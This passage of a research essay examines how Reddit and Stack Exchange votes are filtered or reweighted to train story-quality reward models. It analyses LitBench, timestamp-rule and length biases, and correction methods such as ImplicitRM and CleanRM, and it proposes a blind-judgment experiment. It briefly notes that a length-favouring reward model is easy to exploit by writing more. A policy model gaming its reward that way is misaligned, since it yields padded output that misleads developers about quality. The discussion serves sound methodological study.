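The CVP and CVA both need the direction of every vote, the order in which votes arrived and the text's position at the time of each vote. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could reconstruct such a history from final scores, because a small early mistake changes everything that follows.

Stack Exchange makes most of this available. Its data dumps include a table of votes (Stack Exchange, 2014), which researchers can replay to work out each answer's position. But Lee and colleagues didn't know how the site orders answers with equal scores, which matters most when the first few votes arrive, and Dev and colleagues had to assume that everyone used the default order. Newer dumps may also be less reliable. According to a notice accompanying the Internet Archive's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), Stack Exchange has been adding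 watermarks or false data since the June 2025 release.

Reddit publishes no comparable table, so neither model can run on the existing archive of r/WritingPrompts. Repeated snapshots wouldn't fully solve this. If a story's score rises by three between two snapshots, it may have received three upvotes, or five upvotes and two downvotes, and the CVP and CVA treat those cases very differently.

Reddit has made the task harder even for links. When Stoddard collected the data, Reddit displayed upvotes and downvotes but distorted both to frustrate spammers. Stoddard estimated the true numbers with a machine-learning model trained on old links whose accurate totals were by then available. After a change in 2014, a program had to request each link's upvote ratio separately, so a snapshot of 1,000 links took 1,000 requests instead of one. Stoddard concluded that nobody could collect these ratios regularly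 within Reddit's limits.

Stoddard's regression is therefore the most practical choice for new story threads, because it can work with changes in the net score. Occasional drops in the score would need special treatment, since a Poisson count can't be negative. The model would also need several changes, starting with the age term. For links, this term reflects news going stale and regular visitors having already seen them. In a story thread, votes decline mostly because the prompt loses its audience, which affects every story at the same time.

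Suppose visits halve every three hours and B appears three hours after A. From then on, the two stories have the same audience. But a model that uses each story's own age predicts that A will get half as many votes as B at the same quality and position, because A is three hours older. If the two get equal votes, the model estimates that B is half as good as A. Measuring age from when the prompt appeared, or using the thread's total votes to measure traffic, avoids this mistake.

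The top of the list needs attention too, because nearly all the votes arrive in the first few places and an accurate estimate of visibility matters most there. Stoddard could discard the first five places and still have hundreds of links to study, but many prompts have only a handful of stories.

Snapshots every ten minutes may also be too slow. Half of Stoddard's Reddit links were within one place of their position in the previous snapshot, so the snapshots missed little. But the order in a busy story thread can freeze within minutes, so a builder would have to start recording when the second story appears and take snapshots every minute or so until the order settles.

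## Reward models trained on filtered votes

Better labels should improve a reward model, but how much depends on what the model learns from the text. The main evidence for stories comes from LitBench, in which Fein and colleagues trained the same small model on three versions of the r/WritingPrompts archive, each filtered differently.

### How Fein and colleagues built LitBench

The training stories come from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, a public collection of 265,174 prompts with the text, score and posting time of each story. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) and applied the timestamp rule, the minimum of 10 upvotes and the 25% score gap described earlier. A winning story therefore needs at least 14 upvotes, and many losing stories have close to 10.

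The longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so always choosing the longer story would have been right that often. To correct this, the pairs were sorted into 100 bins by length difference, and pairs were removed until longer and shorter winners were equally common, which lowered the accuracy of that strategy to 50%.

That left 43,827 training pairs from 50,309 stories. Fein and colleagues made the test set with the same steps, using only stories from 2023 onwards. It has 2,480 pairs from 3,543 stories, all newer than the training stories.

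These counts also give a rough estimate of the early advantage. The training data had 395,000 pairs before the timestamp rule and the length steps. Only 34.75% of the pairs that went into balancing had a shorter winner, and the balanced set can contain at most twice that share, so balancing must have removed at least 30% of them. If all the length steps together removed half the pairs, then about 88,000 pairs satisfied the timestamp rule, or 22% of the 395,000. The earlier story would then have had the higher score in nearly four out of five pairs. Early and late stories would have won equally often only if the length steps had removed more than three quarters of the pairs.

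### The comparison of filters

Fein and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on each dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy is the share of LitBench test pairs in which the model gives the preferred story the higher score.

| Training pairs | Filters, besides the minimum score gap | Accuracy levels off at |
|---|---|---|
| 395,000 | At least 10 upvotes | 65% |
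| 1.03 million | Timestamp rule | 70% |
| 43,827 | Timestamp rule, at least 10 upvotes, length limits and balancing | A higher level, not stated in the text |

The smallest dataset gave the best model, although it has less than a twentieth as many pairs as the largest. With 2,480 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain the five-point gap between the first two rows.

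The best-known LitBench result, 78%, comes from a model with eight billion parameters, so subtracting 70% from it would mix the effect of the filters with the effect of model size. In the first version of the paper, Fein and colleagues write that models with one to seven billion parameters, trained on the full LitBench data, beat the best off-the-shelf judge, which scored 73%. If that holds for the model in this comparison, the full set of filters added at least three points to the 70%. But the remark covers two kinds of reward model and may not apply to this one.

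The second dataset adds the timestamp rule, but it also drops the minimum of 10 upvotes and has 2.6 times as many pairs, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Dropping the minimum probably lets in more labels decided by luck. If so, the rule improves the score on this test by more than five points, unless the extra pairs made up for the noise.

The comparison between the second and third rows is also confounded. Fein and colleagues describe the 70% as the result without length filtering, but that dataset also lacks the upvote minimum. A better comparison would start from the full set of filters, remove one at a time, and train on the same number of pairs each time.

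### Testing on labels made by the same rule

The later story wins every pair in the test set and in two of the three training sets. A model can therefore gain accuracy by recognising late stories, even if it is no better at judging quality.

Suppose two models judge quality equally well, and each could pick the winner in 68% of test pairs on quality alone. Suppose the text also contains a weak clue to posting time, such as polish, that points to the later story 60% of the time. A model trained on timestamp pairs learns to favour stories that seem to have been posted later. A model trained on ordinary pairs, in which the earlier story wins four times out of five, learns to favour stories that seem to have been posted earlier. If the quality and timing signals are independent and roughly normally distributed, the first model gets about 70% of the test pairs right and the second about 64%.

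That is close to the gap Fein and colleagues found, and it arises without any difference in judgment between the models. I assumed the 60% for this example.

The real figure would be easy to measure by training a model to guess which of two stories came later and checking how often it is right.

Mistakes in the test labels also affect measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the text, a model that is right about 85% of pairs will score only 78%. Random mistakes like these make every model look worse, while mistakes that correlate with the text make any model trained on the same mistakes look better.

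Off-the-shelf language models provide a partial check on LitBench's labels, because nobody trained them on those labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of those tested in 2025, agreed with 73% of the labels, GPT-4.1 with 70%, and small open models with 56% to 60%. Agreement of 73% on pairs balanced for length suggests that the labels largely reflect differences other readers would notice. The check isn't fully independent, because Fein and colleagues chose the models' instructions by trying several on 500 training pairs, and some of the instructions they tried were to predict Reddit upvotes.

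Fein and colleagues also reduced each pair to 32 interpretable text features to find what distinguishes winners. A simple linear model using those features predicted 61.2% of held-out labels. Winners tended to have more introspection, witty dialogue and stories about storytelling, while losers had more world-building. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels capture writing quality and not just artefacts of popularity.

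The method's features come only from the text, so it couldn't have detected early posting directly. Introspective writing might win because readers like it or because people who post later have had time to add introspection. The largest coefficient in the published list penalizes sustained first-person narration, which is not usually a sign of bad writing.

Later work has kept the match between training and test data. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes LitBench's training pairs in a mixture of 60,000 preference pairs and uses LitBench's test set as one of seven benchmarks. It treats the labels as correct preferences, so part of any gain on LitBench could again come from learning the rule. No published audit seems to have compared LitBench's labels with new readers' judgments.

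### Did the timestamp rule make the winners longer?

Fein and colleagues measured the 65.25% after applying the timestamp rule, and they don't give the share without it. They report that the model trained on 1.03 million timestamp pairs strongly favored longer stories, but they don't discuss whether the model trained without the rule did too.

The archive includes the pairs that the timestamp rule discards, in which the earlier story won, so one can count how often the winner was longer in those. If the share is also about 65%, the rule had little effect on the preference for longer stories, and readers probably upvote longer stories more. If it is much lower, late stories tend to be longer and the rule turned that into a preference for length.

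Suppose the longer story wins 55% of the discarded pairs, compared with 65.25% of the kept pairs. In log-odds, these shares are 0.20 and 0.63. Readers' preference for length raises both figures, while the greater length of late stories lowers the first and raises the second. The preference is therefore roughly their average, 0.42, and the timing effect is half their difference, 0.21. Timing would account for about a third of the imbalance in the kept pairs, and without it the longer story would win about 60% of the time.

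Balancing removes an error if the length imbalance comes from timing. If readers really do prefer longer stories, balancing removes a real preference from the data, and a model that has learned that preference scores lower on the balanced test set. A developer may still want to balance, because a reward model that favours length is easy to exploit by writing more.

### What new readers thought

Fein and colleagues tested their eight-billion-parameter reward model on new stories. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Then 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. In the first version of the paper, Fein and colleagues report that people chose the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The published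 version gives 56.4% and 43.6%.

The model's judgments evidently carry over to new readers to some extent, but 56% is low for such an easy comparison. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two stories picked at random. If the strength of readers' preferences is proportional to that gap, they would agree with the model on less than 52% of random pairs. The stories may also have been too similar for readers to have strong preferences, since only two closely related models wrote them.

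The study doesn't measure whether the filters matter to readers, because every choice came from a model trained on the fully filtered data. It could have tested this by also ranking the same 64 stories with the two models from the comparison above and showing people those choices too.

The published version adds results on five outside benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Fein and colleagues note that this task differs from comparing whole stories written by people. Even so, a reward model that predicts filtered Reddit votes well can perform near chance on other writing.

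*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests on human judgments instead of votes. Its benchmark has 1,133 sets of four stories. For each set, annotators either checked a ranking by four language models or, where the models disagreed strongly, ranked the stories themselves. This keeps Reddit's exposure bias out of the test, although the annotators who checked a ranking weren't judging blind.

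Xia and colleagues constructed their training data less carefully. In about 6,000 pairs of stories from the Chinese site Douban, the preferred story is the one with more readers. (They refer to upvotes in the introduction but to readership in the detailed description.) Readership is the exposure *N* in the score equation, so these labels could record visibility almost directly. Their reward model still beat all the others on their benchmark, but this doesn't show that the labels are sound, because the 6,000 pairs make up only about 6% of the training data.

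### Models trained on Stanford's data

Stanford trained two reward models on its Reddit preferences together with Anthropic's data on helpful answers. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 72.8% accuracy on the Reddit test set, and the 780-million-parameter model reached 72.0%. A model trained on the Reddit data alone does about as well, with accuracies from 65% to 80% depending on the forum. Stanford split the data by post, so no thread appears in both the training and test sets, but the timestamp rule produced the labels in both. Stanford reports no model trained on pairs labeled without the rule, so we can't tell from these accuracies what the rule contributes.

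Stanford used cooking forum data to test the effect of the score ratio. It trained one model on all pairs and another only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. The second model did better on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and about as well on the rest.

So training on clear wins seems to help with close contests, which is reassuring because a ratio filter removes close contests from the training data. A ratio of 2 guards against both luck and modest differences in exposure, and the result doesn't show which mattered. The limit of five pairs per post may also have helped, since it stops a model from seeing the same comments over and over, which Stanford warns makes overfitting easy.

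### Reward models trained on reweighted feedback

Nobody appears to have trained one reward model on filtered story votes and another on the same votes reweighted. The closest work uses other kinds of feedback.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as a user copying a chatbot's answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and tend to copy answers of that kind, just as a reader upvotes a story only if they see it and like it. In both cases, a missing signal doesn't necessarily mean dislike.

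They took three datasets with explicit ratings, turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hid some of the likes at random, with a probability that varied between answers. They trained reward models on what remained and tested them on the original ratings. The table shows each model's *R*² on those ratings.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing signal as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
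| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM, their method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse propensity weighting hardly helped, and on HelpSteer it made results worse. It gives more weight to the observed likes but still treats the hidden ones as dislikes. ImplicitRM instead estimates how likely each missing signal is to be a hidden like. It uses the formula from the click model fitted by expectation maximisation, where *q* is now the estimated chance that a user likes the answer and *p* the chance that a user who likes it would copy it. With *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.2, there is still a 55% chance that a user who didn't copy the answer liked it, so the model trains on the missing copy as 0.55 of a like and 0.45 of a dislike.

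ImplicitRM's rewards also produced a safer chatbot. When Wang and colleagues used them to train a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it scored 0.93 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, compared with 0.84 using the naive method.

These gains may not carry over to story votes. ImplicitRM estimates both *p* and *q* from the text, but as with clicks on a single result in a single position, the data directly determine only their product. The method is proven unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are correct. A story's exposure depends mostly on its timing and position, so a version for Reddit would need those as inputs. Still, the large gains suggest that how a method treats missing votes can matter more than how it weights the votes people cast.

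Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, deal with wrong labels by adding a few trusted ones. They note that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal how often each kind of example is mislabelled. If μ is the chance that a true like appears as a dislike and ν the chance of the reverse, their corrected label is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

where *r* is 1 for a recorded like and 0 for a dislike. This subtracts and then divides, just like the affine correction for trust in top search results. With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a recorded like counts as 1.5 and a recorded dislike as −0.17, and on average the errors cancel.

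The two error rates vary from text to text. CleanRM adjusts its estimates of them until the texts and their corrected labels together match the trusted sample as closely as possible. It outperformed other methods for noisy labels in the paper's experiments. On r/WritingPrompts, a few hundred blind judgments could serve as the trusted sample if they cover early and late stories and both busy and quiet prompts.

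A simpler option is to remove the influence of known causes from the score before training. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) shows on several real datasets that language models fine-tuned directly on recorded outcomes can learn spurious correlations. It proposes DeconfoundLM, which subtracts the effect of known confounders from the reward. For stories, these confounders would include posting time and the size of the prompt's audience. Position is harder to correct for because a good story earns a better position, so subtracting the whole effect of position would also remove part of the score that reflects the story's quality.

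### An experiment to compare the corrections

A fair comparison needs one pool of stories to which every correction can apply. The existing archive has scores and posting times, which is enough for the filters, but no positions. Someone would have to record new threads every minute or so while people are voting, then make several training sets from the same stories:

- The higher score wins.
- The timestamp rule.
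- Pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, with either story allowed to win.
- Scores scaled to equal exposure, using the expected votes for each position.
- Quality estimates from a regression like Stoddard's.

The minimum score, the score gap and the treatment of length should be the same for every method. The same base model should be trained several times with each method, both on all the pairs the method yields and on a set of equal size for every method. Reweighting keeps pairs that filters discard, so it could perform better on the full sets just because it has more data, and training on equal-sized sets would show whether it did.

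The test set should come from different prompts, with pairs drawn at random regardless of score. Readers would see the two stories in each pair in random order, without scores, dates or usernames, and say which they prefer.

This need not take many judgments. Suppose one model agrees with the majority of readers five points more often than another, the two models disagree on 20% of pairs, and a single reader sides with the majority 65% of the time. With one reader per pair, the five-point difference shrinks to 1.5 points, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 7,000 pairs, or 7,000 judgments. With 11 readers per pair, it takes about 1,300 pairs but 14,000 judgments, so it's better to spread readers over many pairs than to have several judge each of a few.

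Most of those judgments are unnecessary, because a pair on which both models agree can't show which model is better. Readers need to judge only the roughly 1,400 pairs on which the models disagree. At about five minutes per pair and the $12 an hour that Fein and colleagues paid, this would cost roughly $1,400. Comparing five methods would cost more, because there would be more pairs on which at least two models disagree.

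Paid readers may have different tastes from Reddit's voters, so a second test set should come from threads in contest mode, which hides scores and shuffles the stories. If a correction improves accuracy on this set but not on the paid readers' judgments, it has recovered the voters' preferences, and the remaining disagreement is about taste.

Running the same models on LitBench's test set would show how much of the original gain came from matching the rule. If the timestamp model leads the raw-score model by five points on LitBench but by only one on the blind pairs, most of its lead on LitBench came from matching the rule. Splitting the blind pairs by whether readers preferred the earlier or later story would also show whether a model has learned to favour late stories. Such a model will do well on pairs where readers preferred the later story and badly on the others, even if its overall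 accuracy is respectable.
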